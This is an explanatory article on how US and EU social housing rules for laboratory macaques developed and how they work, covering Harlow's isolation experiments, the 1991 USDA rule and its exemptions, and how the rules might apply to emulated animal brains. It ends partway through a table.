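# Social housing rules for laboratory primates and other social animals, and how they would apply to emulated animals

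## What social housing rules require, and what an emulated animal is

Social housing rules, some in law and some in professional guidance, require laboratories to keep animals of social species with others. The most detailed rules concern primates. Most of the monkeys that scientists use to test vaccines and to study infections and the brain are macaques. Macaques live in troops in the wild, but in a laboratory one may live alone in a cage less than a metre across. An emulated animal is a computer model that reproduces an animal's brain closely enough to behave as that brain would, run with a simulated body and surroundings. Nobody has yet emulated a monkey. If somebody does, perhaps to spare real monkeys, the question will arise whether it needs company, and the rules for real macaques are an obvious place to look for an answer.

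The most important laws are those of the United States and the European Union. In 1985, Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act to require that facilities promote the psychological well-being of primates, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued a detailed regulation to implement this in 1991. The current text, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires each facility to write and follow a plan that covers, among other things, the social needs of primates that live in groups in nature. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) applies to laboratory animals in general and requires social housing for all except naturally solitary ones. It allows single housing only on limited grounds and for the shortest time necessary.

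### From isolation to the group

People who work with laboratory primates do not always mean the same thing by "social". *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates* (Baker, Sewell and Prescott, 2026) surveyed 49 facilities in the EU, the UK and the US, so it had to define the term. It sorted housing as follows.

| Arrangement | What the animal has | Place in the survey |
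|---|---|---|
| Isolation housing | No sight, sound or smell of other animals | Not part of it |
| Single housing | Sight and smell of others, and usually their sounds, but no touch | Single |
| Protected contact | Touch through bars or mesh, separate enclosures | Single |
| Intermittent pairing | A shared space with a partner for part of the day or week | Single |
| Continuous pairing | A shared space with one partner all the time | Social |
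| Group housing (indoors, outdoors or both) | A shared space with several others | Social |

The companion is usually a conspecific, meaning an animal of the same species, though another compatible species will sometimes do.

Baker and colleagues count two intermediate arrangements as single housing: protected contact, in which a monkey can touch a partner through mesh, and intermittent pairing, in which it can spend whole days with one. They base this on the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, the main professional handbook in the US. The *Guide* encourages facilities to offer touch to singly housed animals, which implies that an animal with touch alone is still singly housed. It also treats part-time contact as a "social experience" that falls short of social housing.

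There is a fair case for drawing the line there, since macaques huddle and embrace a good deal at night, as Baker and colleagues point out, and pairs that staff separate every evening lose that contact. The case is weaker for pairs that have protected contact through mesh. In the comparison that Baker and colleagues cite, rhesus macaques benefited less from protected contact than from full contact, but long-tailed macaques, the other species that laboratories use in large numbers, showed no such difference.

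Records from the California National Primate Research Center give an idea of how much the share of animals counted as socially housed depends on the definition. *Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms in Monkey Research* uses data on 1,327 rhesus macaques that lived indoors there. It includes only animals with data on abnormal behaviour, so they may not be a fair sample of the colony. The centre kept 685 of them alone in standard cages of 0.58 by 0.66 by 0.81 metres, 405 with a partner during the day but not overnight, 106 with a partner behind a mesh grate, and 314 with a partner all the time. (Some monkeys are counted in more than one group.) By the survey's definition, only the 314 lived socially, about a quarter of the total. Including the daytime pairs could raise the share to a little over half.

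### The parts of a rule

A social housing rule must specify which animals it covers, what contact they must have, who may make exceptions, on what grounds and for how long, and who checks compliance. Suppose a US laboratory wants to infect rhesus macaques with SIV, the monkey virus related to HIV, and house each one alone while it does so.

The US regulation covers the social needs of primates known to live in groups in nature, such as rhesus macaques. The European directive includes every laboratory animal that is not naturally solitary, so it would cover macaques too. On a plain reading, the European directive would also cover a primate whose habits nobody knew, but the American provision on social grouping would not.

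The European directive requires stable groups of compatible animals. If an animal has to live alone, it must keep some contact with others by sight, sound, smell or touch. Under the American rules, a singly housed primate must be able to see and hear animals of its own or a compatible species, unless the attending veterinarian, who is responsible for the facility's animals, decides that this would endanger the primate.

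Staff have to judge whether animals are "compatible", and they can get it wrong. Macaques may fight when they meet, so most facilities let them see each other or touch through mesh before they share a cage. Many then wait for friendly behaviour, such as grooming, before they call the introduction a success. Baker and colleagues doubt that this is a good test for rhesus macaques. Grooming is rare during the short time staff are watching, and it is a rather poor predictor of how a pair will get on later. Tolerating each other at close range and threatening a third monkey together are better predictors. A facility that relies on grooming may separate a pair that would have lasted, and if no other partners are available, both monkeys go back to living alone.

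The laboratory needs an exemption to keep its SIV monkeys apart. Under the US regulation, the attending veterinarian can exempt a monkey for its health or well-being. The facility's animal care committee (IACUC), which approves experiments, can exempt a monkey for scientific reasons set out in the research proposal. This is usually called a scientific exemption. The facility employs or contracts the veterinarian, and US regulations require the committee to include at least one member with no other tie to the facility. Neither needs USDA's approval to grant an exemption.

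The permitted grounds for housing an animal alone are similar in the EU, the UK and the US. Baker and colleagues group them as scientific, behavioural (including welfare) and clinical. The SIV laboratory would rely on scientific grounds. According to *Refinements in Clinical and Behavioral Management for Macaques on Infectious Disease Protocols*, the main reason researchers give in such projects is that partners may pass the virus to each other in saliva or blood, for instance during a fight. Whether this is enough depends partly on where the laboratory is. *Opportunities for Refinement of Non-Human Primate Vaccine Studies* describes variation in what counts as reasonable grounds for an exemption in infectious disease studies, some of which last several months. The listed grounds do not include a lack of money, space, staff or a suitable partner, but facilities still keep monkeys alone for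 these reasons.

How long a monkey may be housed alone is a separate question from the grounds for doing so. Baker and colleagues see no need for single housing before the monkeys are given the virus, because they have nothing to catch from one another. They also recommend infecting the monkeys at the same time, so that those at the same stage can be partners. The European directive limits single housing to the minimum period necessary. The US regulation instead requires a review at least every 30 days for a veterinarian's exemption, unless the monkey's condition is permanent, and at least once a year for a committee's. Nothing in the text stops a committee from renewing a scientific exemption year after year.

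Compliance checks rely largely on written records. A US facility keeps records of its exemptions and must show them on request to officials from the USDA or a federal agency that funds the work. Many facilities also seek accreditation from AAALAC International, whose assessors use the *Guide* in the US and the directive in EU countries.

### Engineering standards and performance standards

A regulator can prescribe what a facility must do, or it can prescribe what the facility must achieve. AAALAC International's *Application of Performance Standards* (2025) gives the name engineering standards to requirements that are rigid and measurable, with minimum enclosure size as a typical example. The US regulation has a table of such sizes. A primate of a species that typically weighs between 3 and 10 kilograms must have at least 0.40 square metres of floor and 76 centimetres of height. Two of them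 in one enclosure need 0.80 square metres between them, though no extra height. An inspector can settle the matter with a tape measure, which is the great merit of this kind of rule, but the measurement gives no information about how the monkeys are doing. (Even here the regulation leaves a way out: a committee may approve an "innovative" enclosure that misses the figures if it has enough volume and lets the animals behave as their species does.)

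A performance standard describes a result and lets the facility decide how to achieve it. Social housing is the usual example. The National Academies' *Design, Implementation, Monitoring, and Sharing of Performance Standards for Laboratory Animal Use* (2015) records a talk by Patricia Turner, a specialist in laboratory animal science, on how the committee behind the 2011 edition of the *Guide* approached such standards. Under that edition, single housing of a social species should be the exception, and a facility must justify it by the needs of the experiment or by a veterinary concern. Staff have to know how the species behaves to work out how to meet this standard.

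Turner's best evidence for the approach is what institutions learned from it. The standard made them reconsider animals they had usually kept alone, including rabbits and male mice. Mice of one common laboratory strain, BALB/c, turned out to live in same-sex groups for long periods with little fighting if the groups were formed by five or six weeks of age and had enough resources in the cage. Institutions would probably not have discovered this by following a table of cage sizes.

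The drawback of a performance standard is that it works only if someone defines the result in advance and then measures it, as Turner stressed. Without measurement, facilities can use the flexibility to do as they like. Turner also reported that after the *Guide* appeared, its committee received requests to "just tell me what to do". The *Guide* uses "must" for duties and "should" for strong recommendations that circumstances can override. Social housing is a "should", although many institutions have made it a "must" in their own standards.

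Social housing is also a performance standard only in a slightly loose sense. A performance standard specifies a result, which here is an animal in good psychological condition, and company is a means to that result. The US requirement of a plan adequate to promote well-being is close to a pure performance standard. The European requirement of stable, compatible groups prescribes a means, but only in outline, so it falls between a performance standard and a detailed rule about means.

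### Emulated animals

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines emulation more strictly than simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, by any internal process, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal chain of causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would have the memory or report that it was missing. What the report calls a "minimal brain emulation" needs, among other things, a complete and verified map of the connections between neurons, a realistic variety of cell types, connections that grow and disappear with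 experience, and the chemical systems that adjust how neurons respond. To behave, it also needs a simulated or robotic body that supplies its senses and carries out its movements.

Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of an emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly but was biologically meaningless, as they had intended. Real emulation is still some way off, even for small animals. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined recent "virtual fly" demonstrations and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

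Housing is worth considering this early because the scientific value of an emulated animal and the moral worry about it both come from its likeness to the original. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a notice on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website about a talk by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, calls a perfect copy of an animal "the ideal lab animal". It then suggests that an experiment too painful for the animal may also be too painful for the copy.

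The same reasoning applies to companionship. Macaques housed in pairs show less abnormal behaviour and fewer signs of stress than macaques housed alone, and their immune responses differ. A model that ran identically with and without a companion would fail to reproduce part of how the macaque brain works, and it would be a bad substitute in any experiment that stress can affect. A model good enough to replace the monkey should respond to solitude roughly as the monkey does, though whether it would feel anything is an open question.

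Some of the existing rules would be hard to apply to such a model. It is not obvious what 0.40 square metres of floor would mean in a simulated room, though a requirement for company or well-being would still make sense. Researchers copy one animal's brain, so an emulated macaque would run without the sight, sound or smell of another monkey unless somebody added one. Both legal regimes normally protect real macaques from this kind of isolation housing, even those that live alone.

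## Isolation experiments and single caging before 1985

The best-known evidence on isolation housing comes from the University of Wisconsin, where the psychologist Harry Harlow and colleagues raised infant rhesus macaques alone in the 1960s to study child development, not laboratory housing. The professional consensus had been that affection was irrelevant or even harmful to a child's development, but some researchers who had studied children in orphanages and hospitals thought that separation from the mother did serious emotional harm. Hennessy, Schiml and colleagues (2019), in *Early Attachment Disruption, Inflammation, and Vulnerability for Depression*, credit the monkey experiments with giving these researchers crucial support, though they call the methods extreme by today's standards. When Congress acted in 1985, scientists had known for about twenty years that monkeys raised in isolation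 grow up badly damaged, but federal law still did not require company for any laboratory monkey.

### Total isolation from birth

In *Total social isolation in monkeys*, Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow (1965) put each infant monkey into a stainless-steel chamber a few hours after birth and kept it there, without contact with people or other animals, until it was 3, 6 or 12 months old. They wanted to remove social contact without depriving the infants of sensory stimulation, so they kept the chamber lit at all times and left each infant room to move and explore. White noise at 70 decibels masked most outside sounds, though a loud noise in the corridor could still make a monkey freeze or listen.

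The damage depended on how long the isolation lasted. Monkeys isolated for three months were in a state of shock when released, and one stopped eating and died. The survivors were playing normally with other infants within about a month.

Six months of isolation did far more harm. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes daily tests over eight months, in which pairs of monkeys isolated for that long ("isolates") shared a playroom with pairs of normal monkeys of the same age. The isolates explored less, seldom approached the others and spent much of the time sitting rigidly. The normal monkeys often attacked them without provocation. From about the fifth month, the isolates began to play clumsily with each other and to threaten each other, but they never threatened the normal monkeys.

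Monkeys kept in the chamber for 12 months showed no such improvement. Normal age-mates attacked them so badly that the researchers stopped the tests after ten weeks. Harlow and colleagues wrote that a year of isolation "almost obliterated the animals socially".

Many of the problems lasted into adulthood. *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* (McKinney, Suomi and Harlow, 1975) reports that adult isolates hardly ever mated normally and that they misjudged whom to fight. An isolate might attack a newborn, which normal monkeys rarely do, or fight a dominant male, which normal monkeys avoid doing. According to the chapter, the effects are worst when the isolation is total, begins at birth and lasts at least six months. If any of these conditions is missing, the effects are milder or do not last as long.

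The Wisconsin laboratory housed other monkeys alone from birth in bare wire cages, where they could see and hear their neighbours. Researchers call this partial social isolation. The laboratory did not intend this housing to disturb the monkeys. Harlow's group was trying, without success, to induce mental illness in other infants by giving them abusive artificial mothers. When the British psychiatrist John Bowlby toured the laboratory, he pointed out that the monkeys in the ordinary cages were already severely disturbed. After several years alone, some stared vacantly into space, and some bit their own arms and legs.

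### Recovery with younger companions

The researchers at first thought the effects of six months' isolation were permanent. They tried showing infants slides during the isolation, gradually introducing the infants to the test room, and conditioning them with unpleasant stimuli, but none of this helped much.

Contact with other animals helped isolates somewhat more, sometimes without being intended as treatment. Most females raised in isolation ignored or attacked their first infants, and several killed them. The surviving infants kept climbing back, however, and some mothers gradually stopped resisting. From the fourth month, these mothers punished their infants less than normal mothers do, and they cared for later infants adequately or well. Their sexual behaviour stayed abnormal. In another trial, four animals that had been isolated for six months became noticeably calmer after receiving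 heated cloth dummies to cling to. When the researchers then housed them in pairs, they began to play almost at once, but the play was crude and had not improved six months later.

Normal age-mates had the social skills that an isolate lacked, but they attacked it. Cloth dummies and small infants gave the isolate contact but little chance to learn social skills. Harlow and Suomi therefore thought a normal infant of three or four months would be a better companion, because at that age it still clings to others, is not yet aggressive and is just learning to play.

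The researchers tested the idea on four males that had spent their first six months in total isolation. The companions, or "therapists", were four normal females aged three months. For the first month, each male met the female in the neighbouring compartment of his cage for two hours a day, three days a week. They then moved more and more of the sessions to a playroom, with two males and two females at a time.

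The males first huddled in a corner, and the females went over and clung to them. In the home cage, the males were clinging back within a week and joining in play within two weeks, though both steps took longer in the playroom. Rocking and repetitive movements had fallen to near-normal levels by the fourth month, and by the sixth the males did not differ from their companions. At one year old, the males explored, moved about and played about as much as the females did. *Monkey Psychiatrists*, a report on the same method written for psychiatrists, also describes disturbed behaviour almost disappearing within six months.

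This is good evidence that six months of isolation need not damage a monkey permanently, but the experiment had only four isolates. It also had no untreated group, so the comparison is with earlier isolates that had done badly. The companions had themselves grown up without mothers, so they were normal only compared with other nursery-reared monkeys. The isolates' play also recovered less fully in the playroom than in the home cage. At a year old, the males were too young to show whether they would mate normally, which earlier isolates had failed to do.

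The males seem to have done more than copy their companions, who were all female. Young female macaques mostly chase each other, but by the end these males were wrestling, as young males do, though they had each other to practise with. Harlow and Suomi left open how old an isolate could be and still recover.

The most useful finding for housing is probably how much the choice of companion matters. Monkeys damaged by isolation made little progress among normal monkeys of their own age but a great deal among younger ones. A rule that simply required company could have put isolates in with the animals that attacked them.

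### How far the results apply to ordinary cages

The Wisconsin experiments are weaker evidence against ordinary single caging than they first appear, though the campaign group Rise for Animals may well be right in calling it obvious that social animals suffer when people isolate them. A typical singly caged laboratory monkey was a juvenile or adult in a room full of other monkeys, and it had often spent its early life with its mother or in a troop. The infants in the steel chambers had no such company. Ordinary caging usually met only one of the conditions that McKinney and colleagues list for the worst effects, the one about duration.

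The explanations that scientists were considering at the time also mostly concern infants. McKinney and colleagues list four: an isolated infant's senses might waste away from lack of use, some part of its nervous system might fail to mature without the right input, it might miss early lessons that it could not make up later, or it might be reacting to the shock of moving from an empty chamber to a busy room. The researchers could reject the last explanation because infants that had got used to the test room during their isolation did about as badly as the others. The recovery experiment also counts against any strict version of the idea that a monkey must learn to be social in its first months or never.

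The remaining explanations concern how a young animal develops, and none of them gives a reason to expect the same damage in a macaque that grew up in a troop and was first caged alone at age five. Such a monkey might suffer in other ways, for instance from stress or from having nothing to do, but the isolation experiments did not test for that.

The monkeys in wire cages are a closer match because they had the same sort of contact with their neighbours as any singly caged monkey. But they too had lived alone from birth, so their self-biting could have resulted from their upbringing, their housing at the time, or both. Giving such monkeys company as adults can help separate these causes. Missakian (1972), in *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity*, did this with three severely disturbed males that had grown up deprived of company and lived in single cages.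 After they joined a group of rhesus macaques, two of the three paced and attacked themselves less. This suggests that living alone was sustaining some of the abnormal behaviour, though three animals is a small sample. Direct comparisons of adults housed alone and in pairs are better evidence, but most of them came later.

The experiments are much stronger evidence about infants, because a laboratory that took newborns from their mothers and caged them singly was raising them in almost the same conditions that had produced the disturbed monkeys at Wisconsin.

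### Why laboratories caged monkeys singly

Disease was an important reason for housing monkeys singly. Many laboratory monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s came from the wild, and some arrived with tuberculosis. Keeping each monkey in its own cage prevented infection through bites and shared food, and made it easier to notice which animal was ill. It was less useful against diseases that spread through the air of a shared room, such as tuberculosis.

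Disease control backfired in Harlow's own laboratory, which first separated infant monkeys from their mothers to build a disease-free breeding colony and then found that the monkeys would not breed. One summer the staff put 15 males and 15 females on an island at the zoo in Madison, and by the end of the summer they had not seen a single normal mating.

Staff also worried about injuries, because macaques bite hard and strangers often fight. But single caging probably made this problem worse. The Wisconsin isolates could not cope with normal monkeys and were attacked. Ordinary caging would have done less damage, but a colony that raised its young alone would still have produced monkeys that were bad at living together. When staff tried to house them together, the fights would have looked like evidence that they needed separate cages.

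Laboratories also caged monkeys singly because it was convenient. A monkey alone in a small cage is easy to catch, and many laboratory cages have a movable back wall that brings the animal to the front for an injection. Researchers can also measure what it eats and collect its urine without confusing it with another monkey's. Most of these advantages apply for only part of the day. Drawing blood, for example, takes minutes, and a partition can keep two monkeys apart for that long.

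Single cages were also cheap. They stacked in racks, so a room could hold many of them, and staff did not have to spend time matching partners or watching introductions. A laboratory already full of single cages would have had to buy new ones to house animals together, and before 1985 no federal rule required that.

### The laws of 1966 and 1970

The first federal law on laboratory animals was the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act of August 1966. According to *The Animal Welfare Act*, a legislative history from USDA, the law applied to dealers in dogs and cats and to laboratories that used dogs, cats, hamsters, guinea pigs, rabbits or primates. In 1970 Congress shortened the name to the Animal Welfare Act and allowed USDA to regulate other warm-blooded animals in research, exhibitions and the wholesale pet trade.

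The 1966 law gave USDA no power over the care of animals during an experiment and let each facility decide when an experiment was under way. A laboratory could therefore exempt a monkey from the rules by starting an experiment on it. The 1970 law extended the standards of care to animals in experiments but still barred USDA from interfering with the design or conduct of research. That restriction is still in the Act, and USDA relies on it to justify today's scientific exemptions.

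The standards date from February 1967, according to the source note in the eCFR. They covered physical care, such as food, water, cleaning, ventilation, shelter and veterinary treatment. The law mentioned other animals only to require that species be kept apart when necessary.

The cage rule of this period remained in force until 15 February 1994, and *Primary enclosures* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) still prints it beside its replacement. The old rule required enough space for each primate to make "normal postural adjustments with adequate freedom of movement", which in practice meant standing up, lying down and turning round. It also required a floor area at least three times the area the animal covered when standing on all fours. If a macaque on all fours covers about 45 by 20 centimetres, the minimum was 0.27 square metres, roughly two thirds of what the current table requires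 for a monkey of 3 to 10 kilograms.

Both parts of the rule concern the size of the animal's body. A laboratory could meet them by keeping a group in a large pen or one monkey in a small cage. Even a steel isolation chamber would have met them if it was big enough. In *Animal Welfare; Standards* (1991), the notice that introduced the present rules, USDA's inspection agency APHIS confirmed that the psychological well-being of primates did not appear in the regulations it was replacing.

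## The 1985 amendment and the 1991 US regulation

The phrase "psychological well-being" entered federal law on 23 December 1985, when the *Food Security Act of 1985*, a farm bill, amended the Animal Welfare Act. The amendment told the Secretary of Agriculture to write minimum standards that would give primates a "physical environment" good enough to support their psychological well-being. Congress did not define psychological well-being, so USDA had to decide what it meant in practice.

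### What Congress wrote

Senator Robert Dole, a Kansas Republican, sponsored the provisions on laboratory animals. The House bill had nothing like them. Accounts of the law usually credit the words about primates to Senator John Melcher, a Montana Democrat and veterinarian.

Members of both houses then agreed on a single text, which *House Conference Report 99-447* (1985) explains. The report lists several ways to provide exercise for dogs, such as runs, roomier housing or regular time outside the cage. It describes the aim for primates in a single sentence, as "adequate space equipped with devices for exercise" suited to the animal's natural instincts and habits, and does not mention companionship.

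This and the words "physical environment" in the statute suggest that the negotiators were thinking of a larger cage with something to climb on. Macaques naturally live in troops, but the report mentions natural habits only to describe what the exercise equipment should suit. Anyone who wanted a social housing rule had to derive it from the idea of psychological well-being, with little support in the negotiators' stated intent.

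The negotiators also spelled out limits on USDA's power over research. The Secretary may not make rules about the "design, outlines, or guidelines of actual research". The Secretary also may not regulate how researchers carry out experiments, except for certain matters such as pain relief and care after surgery. Inspectors may not interrupt an experiment. The bans on rulemaking apply to research "as determined by such research facility", which gives the facility considerable say over where USDA's authority ends.

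It is unclear whether these limits apply to housing. The same Act requires USDA to set housing standards, and housing is usually a matter of animal care. But if a researcher makes single housing part of an experiment's design, a rule against it would arguably dictate that design. The Act also allows exceptions to standards of care when a research protocol specifies them, and it requires a report to the animal care committee explaining each one.

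Some scientific exemption was therefore hard to avoid. Congress did not specify how strong the reasons for one had to be or how often anyone had to review them.

This law introduced the committees. The head of each facility appoints at least three members, including a veterinarian, and the committee must inspect the animals' quarters at least twice a year. USDA must inspect each research facility at least once a year.

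### The 1989 draft and its replacement

USDA announced in 1986 that it intended to write new rules but did not propose any for primates until March 1989. Freidman reports in *Proposed USDA Regulations Feed Dispute Over Care Of Primates In The Laboratory* that a lawsuit by animal rights activists forced officials to publish a draft in a hurry, and that primate researchers then sent in a large number of complaints.

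The draft would have required facilities to keep primates in pairs, family groups or other compatible groups "whenever possible", as long as this was consistent with the animals' health, safety and well-being. A facility could have kept a primate alone if a procedure approved by its committee ruled out social housing. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted USDA's reasons in its judgment on the final rule, *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman* (2000): primates need contact with other primates, and scientists regard social deprivation as "psychologically debilitating to social animals".

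USDA received 10,686 comments by the deadline, most of them about primates or about dogs and cats, which the draft also covered. The judgment singles out two critics. One, the American Psychological Association, had told USDA before the draft appeared how widely primate species differ. Some live in troops of 50 to 100 or more, some in groups of 10 to 20, and others in pairs or almost entirely alone.

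The University of Chicago responded to the draft by warning that group housing could lead to more wounds and spread respiratory and intestinal infections. It blamed group housing for a recent outbreak of simian AIDS. It added that monkeys in compatible groups still threaten, chase and bite one another, pull hair, and drive subordinates away from food and shelter.

The psychologists' point counts against a single rule for more than 240 species, but USDA could have addressed it by limiting the requirement to species that live in groups, as the final rule does. The point was not a reason to relax the rule for macaques. The university's objection is harder to answer because it applies to macaques, and even to groups that get on well. But the draft allowed pairs, in which a monkey has only one companion to fight with or catch a disease from, and it already made exceptions for health and safety.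 It probably mattered more that a facility would have needed a reason for every monkey it kept alone.

USDA published a new draft in August 1990. It dropped the requirement that facilities group their primates and instead required them to write a plan with "specific provisions to address the social needs" of species known to live in groups in the wild. The plan had to follow accepted professional standards and the attending veterinarian's directions.

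Suppose an inspector found forty macaques, each in its own cage. Under the 1989 draft, the facility would have had to explain why it had not grouped them. Under the 1990 draft, the inspector would have had to read the facility's plan and decide whether it addressed the monkeys' social needs, a requirement the facility could meet much more easily on paper.

The new draft drew 11,932 comments: 10,051 from members of the public and welfare groups, 1,372 from researchers, and 509 from dealers and exhibitors. (The judgment gives the total as 11,392, apparently a transposition of two digits.) USDA kept the 1990 wording on social needs in the final rule, which it published on 15 February 1991.

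### Why USDA did not require company

In the notice accompanying the final rule, APHIS accepted most of the case for social housing but declined to require it. The agency found that group housing generally promotes well-being more reliably than individual housing, and that monkeys kept individually show significantly more stereotyped behaviour (repetitive actions such as pacing).

APHIS also rejected most of the opposing arguments. One commenter thought individual housing was appropriate in experiments of up to 12 months. APHIS replied that it knew of no data showing that primates can spend a year alone without distress. Others worried about the cost of extra staff. APHIS thought some extra staffing would be reasonable, and pointed out that housing monkeys in groups can take less work than housing them separately. A few commenters claimed that keeping primates caged for life was good for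 them. APHIS answered that housing them individually without addressing their social needs would break the rule.

APHIS chose flexibility mainly because needs differ among species and among individuals, so one detailed set of standards for all of them might do harm. It considered how a facility met the animals' social needs less important than whether the facility met them. This is sensible if an inspector can tell whether those needs have been met. But APHIS also wrote that psychological well-being "does not lend itself to precise definition", and it gave no measure of success. The rule therefore lacked the defined result for social needs that a performance standard depends on.

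APHIS described well-being as a balance of enough space, things to do, and social interaction "with other nonhuman primates or humans". The words "or humans" allow a plan to count a monkey's time with its keeper as part of its social life. APHIS expected group housing to be the best method in most cases, but it said so in an explanatory notice, which is weaker than a requirement in the rule.

Some members of Congress had written to the White House budget office to ask for specific standards. APHIS countered by citing a later conference report on agricultural spending, in which congressional negotiators said they expected it to use performance standards where these would not undermine a minimum level of care or make the Act unenforceable.

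The 1985 law also required USDA to consult the Department of Health and Human Services. A representative of the department's National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's primate research, worked closely with APHIS on the rule. Many commenters believed that other agencies had weakened it. APHIS replied that the rule was stricter than the one it replaced and had the same goal as the 1989 draft. Both statements are fair, but neither shows that requiring a plan would lead facilities to house as many monkeys together as requiring group housing would.

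Cost was another reason. APHIS estimated that the final rule, which also covered dogs and cats, would require $144 million of capital spending and then $26 million a year, or about $408 million in total present value. That roughly matches what the figures give if the annual cost continues forever and is discounted at 10 percent, the rate APHIS used for small businesses. Research facilities would bear more than 71 percent of the capital spending and about 81 percent of the annual cost.

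The 1989 version would have cost $1.75 billion, over four times as much. Some of the saving was unrelated to monkeys. For small breeders, dealers and exhibitors, costs came mostly from exercise for dogs, and these businesses' total fell from about $154 million to about $32 million.

APHIS could not put a money value on the benefits to the animals or the public, so it looked for the cheapest way to meet the statute. That favoured performance standards, because each facility could choose the least expensive means. Choosing the cheapest option is reasonable when all the options achieve the same result, but there was little evidence that these would.

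### Section 3.81, clause by clause

The rule took effect on 18 March 1991, and facilities had until 14 August to put the plans into practice (Federal Register, 1991). They had until February 1994 to replace cages that were too small. Clemmitt's *Labs Scurry To Meet Animal Care Mandate* describes laboratories rushing to prepare their plans in 1991, though scientists and administrators were generally pleased with the revised rules.

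The rules on social housing are in section 3.81 of title 9 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under the heading *Environment enhancement to promote psychological well-being*. They apply to laboratories, dealers, and exhibitors such as zoos.

Each facility must base its plan on professional standards "as cited in appropriate professional journals or reference guides" and on the attending veterinarian's directions. It must keep the plan and show it to APHIS on request. Under an earlier proposal, facilities would have had to send their plans to the agency, and the public might then have obtained them through the Freedom of Information Act.

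The National Academies later published a sample plan for an imaginary University of the Southeast, but warned that it was "not a blueprint!" The sample aims to address the social needs of each species and to enrich the cages so that the animals can behave naturally. In 1999, APHIS tried to clarify what a plan should contain, in *Animal Welfare; Draft Policy on Environment Enhancement for Nonhuman Primates*.

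**Social grouping.** The plan must address social needs, but it may include exceptions. A monkey that is vicious, overly aggressive, or weakened by age or a condition such as arthritis should live separately. A monkey that has or may have a contagious disease must be kept away from healthy animals, though a group that has been exposed together may stay together during diagnosis and treatment. Different species may share an enclosure only if they are compatible, do not keep each other from food, water or shelter, and pose no known danger to each other.

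USDA later argued that this list makes social housing the norm, since nobody would list exceptions to something optional. That inference is fair, but facilities have to make it themselves. APHIS wrote in 1991 that the rule did "not specifically call for group housing". The courts soon had to consider whether such a rule satisfies a statute mandating minimum requirements.

The exceptions also lack a timetable. A facility can keep an overly aggressive monkey alone, and section 3.81 sets no date for trying it with another partner.

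A singly housed monkey must be able to see and hear other primates, but the rule doesn't require that it be able to touch them. A facility can therefore comply by keeping rows of single cages in one room, which was already the usual arrangement before 1985.

**Enrichment.** Every enclosure must give the animal ways to carry out behavior typical of its species without hurting itself. The regulation's examples include perches, swings, mirrors, objects to handle, varied food, food that takes work to get, and interaction with a familiar caregiver.

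**Special attention.** Some animals must receive extra help, on the veterinarian's instructions:

- infants and young juveniles
- primates that show signs of psychological distress
- primates in experiments that restrict their activity
- primates housed alone that cannot see and hear others
- great apes that weigh more than 50 kilograms

The rule requires special attention for primates that cannot see or hear others, so it allows isolation housing, although it treats isolation as a problem to be offset. APHIS's examples of special attention were special feeding plans for juveniles and more individual care for distressed animals. When commenters asked for further criteria, it declined to restrict special attention to "a finite list". Special attention does not have to include company, so a facility could respond to a monkey that pulls out its hair because it lives alone by having a keeper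 visit more often, without housing it with another monkey.

Facilities may not keep primates in restraint devices unless the animal's health or an approved experiment requires it, and then only for the shortest period possible. If the restraint lasts more than 12 hours, the animal must have at least one continuous hour of free movement each day. A committee can waive this hour if the experiment requires continuous restraint.

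USDA does not appear to have changed section 3.81 since 1991. The section's wording on compatibility and single housing was the same in May 2025 as in the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. USDA has amended other parts of *Specifications for the Humane Handling, Care, Treatment, and Transportation of Nonhuman Primates*, the set of rules that contains the section, including the provisions on outdoor housing in May 2020.

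### The two exemptions

Apart from the exceptions in the plan, section 3.81 allows the attending veterinarian or the animal care committee to exempt a monkey from the plan itself. The veterinarian must record a reason for each animal. Some commenters wanted the rule to let veterinarians exempt whole groups, but APHIS refused, writing that "no blanket exemptions for groups or conditions are acceptable".

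Commenters also objected to the 30-day review, which does not apply to permanent conditions, and asked for reviews "as needed" instead. APHIS kept the 30-day review because medical conditions often change quickly and it wanted no exemption to last longer than necessary. Others doubted that veterinarians should decide on exemptions, since many rarely deal with healthy primates and may know less about behaviour than other staff. APHIS answered that these exemptions would rest on medical grounds, which veterinarians are trained to assess. This is persuasive for a monkey with a broken arm, but the rule also lets the veterinarian exempt an animal for its well-being, and the answer is less persuasive for a monkey that a keeper considers too nervous for company.

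A committee's scientific exemption can cover some or all of the plan, and the approved proposal must document the basis for the exemption. Several commenters wanted the committee to review these exemptions every 30 days, like medical exemptions, instead of once a year. APHIS replied that research reasons change more slowly than medical ones.

That is true of an experiment's overall aim, but the need for single housing can change from one phase to the next, as it does when researchers first infect the monkeys. A three-month phase could easily start and end between yearly reviews.

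A very large number of commenters asked for a stricter test that would require facilities to document that social housing was interfering with the research. APHIS did not adopt it, and pointed instead to an existing regulation that lets a committee approve exceptions to the standards if the research proposal specifies and justifies them. A researcher therefore has to give a reason the committee accepts, but section 3.81 does not require data to support it.

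When critics called this a loophole, APHIS replied that it had no authority to interfere with approved research. The statute partly supports that answer. But APHIS thought it could require a written basis and a yearly review, so it evidently had some power over the procedure. It could perhaps have asked committees to record whether they had considered pairs, protected contact or a shorter period alone, without telling anyone how to design an experiment.

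### A monkey alone for two years

Suppose the SIV laboratory wants to keep one rhesus macaque alone for a two-year study. The contagious disease exception is not enough to justify this, because it only separates infected monkeys from healthy ones, and two infected macaques could still share a cage. The researcher therefore asks the committee for a scientific exemption, arguing that a partner might pass on its own strain of the virus and confuse the results.

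| Time | What happens | Who decides | Record and review under section 3.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
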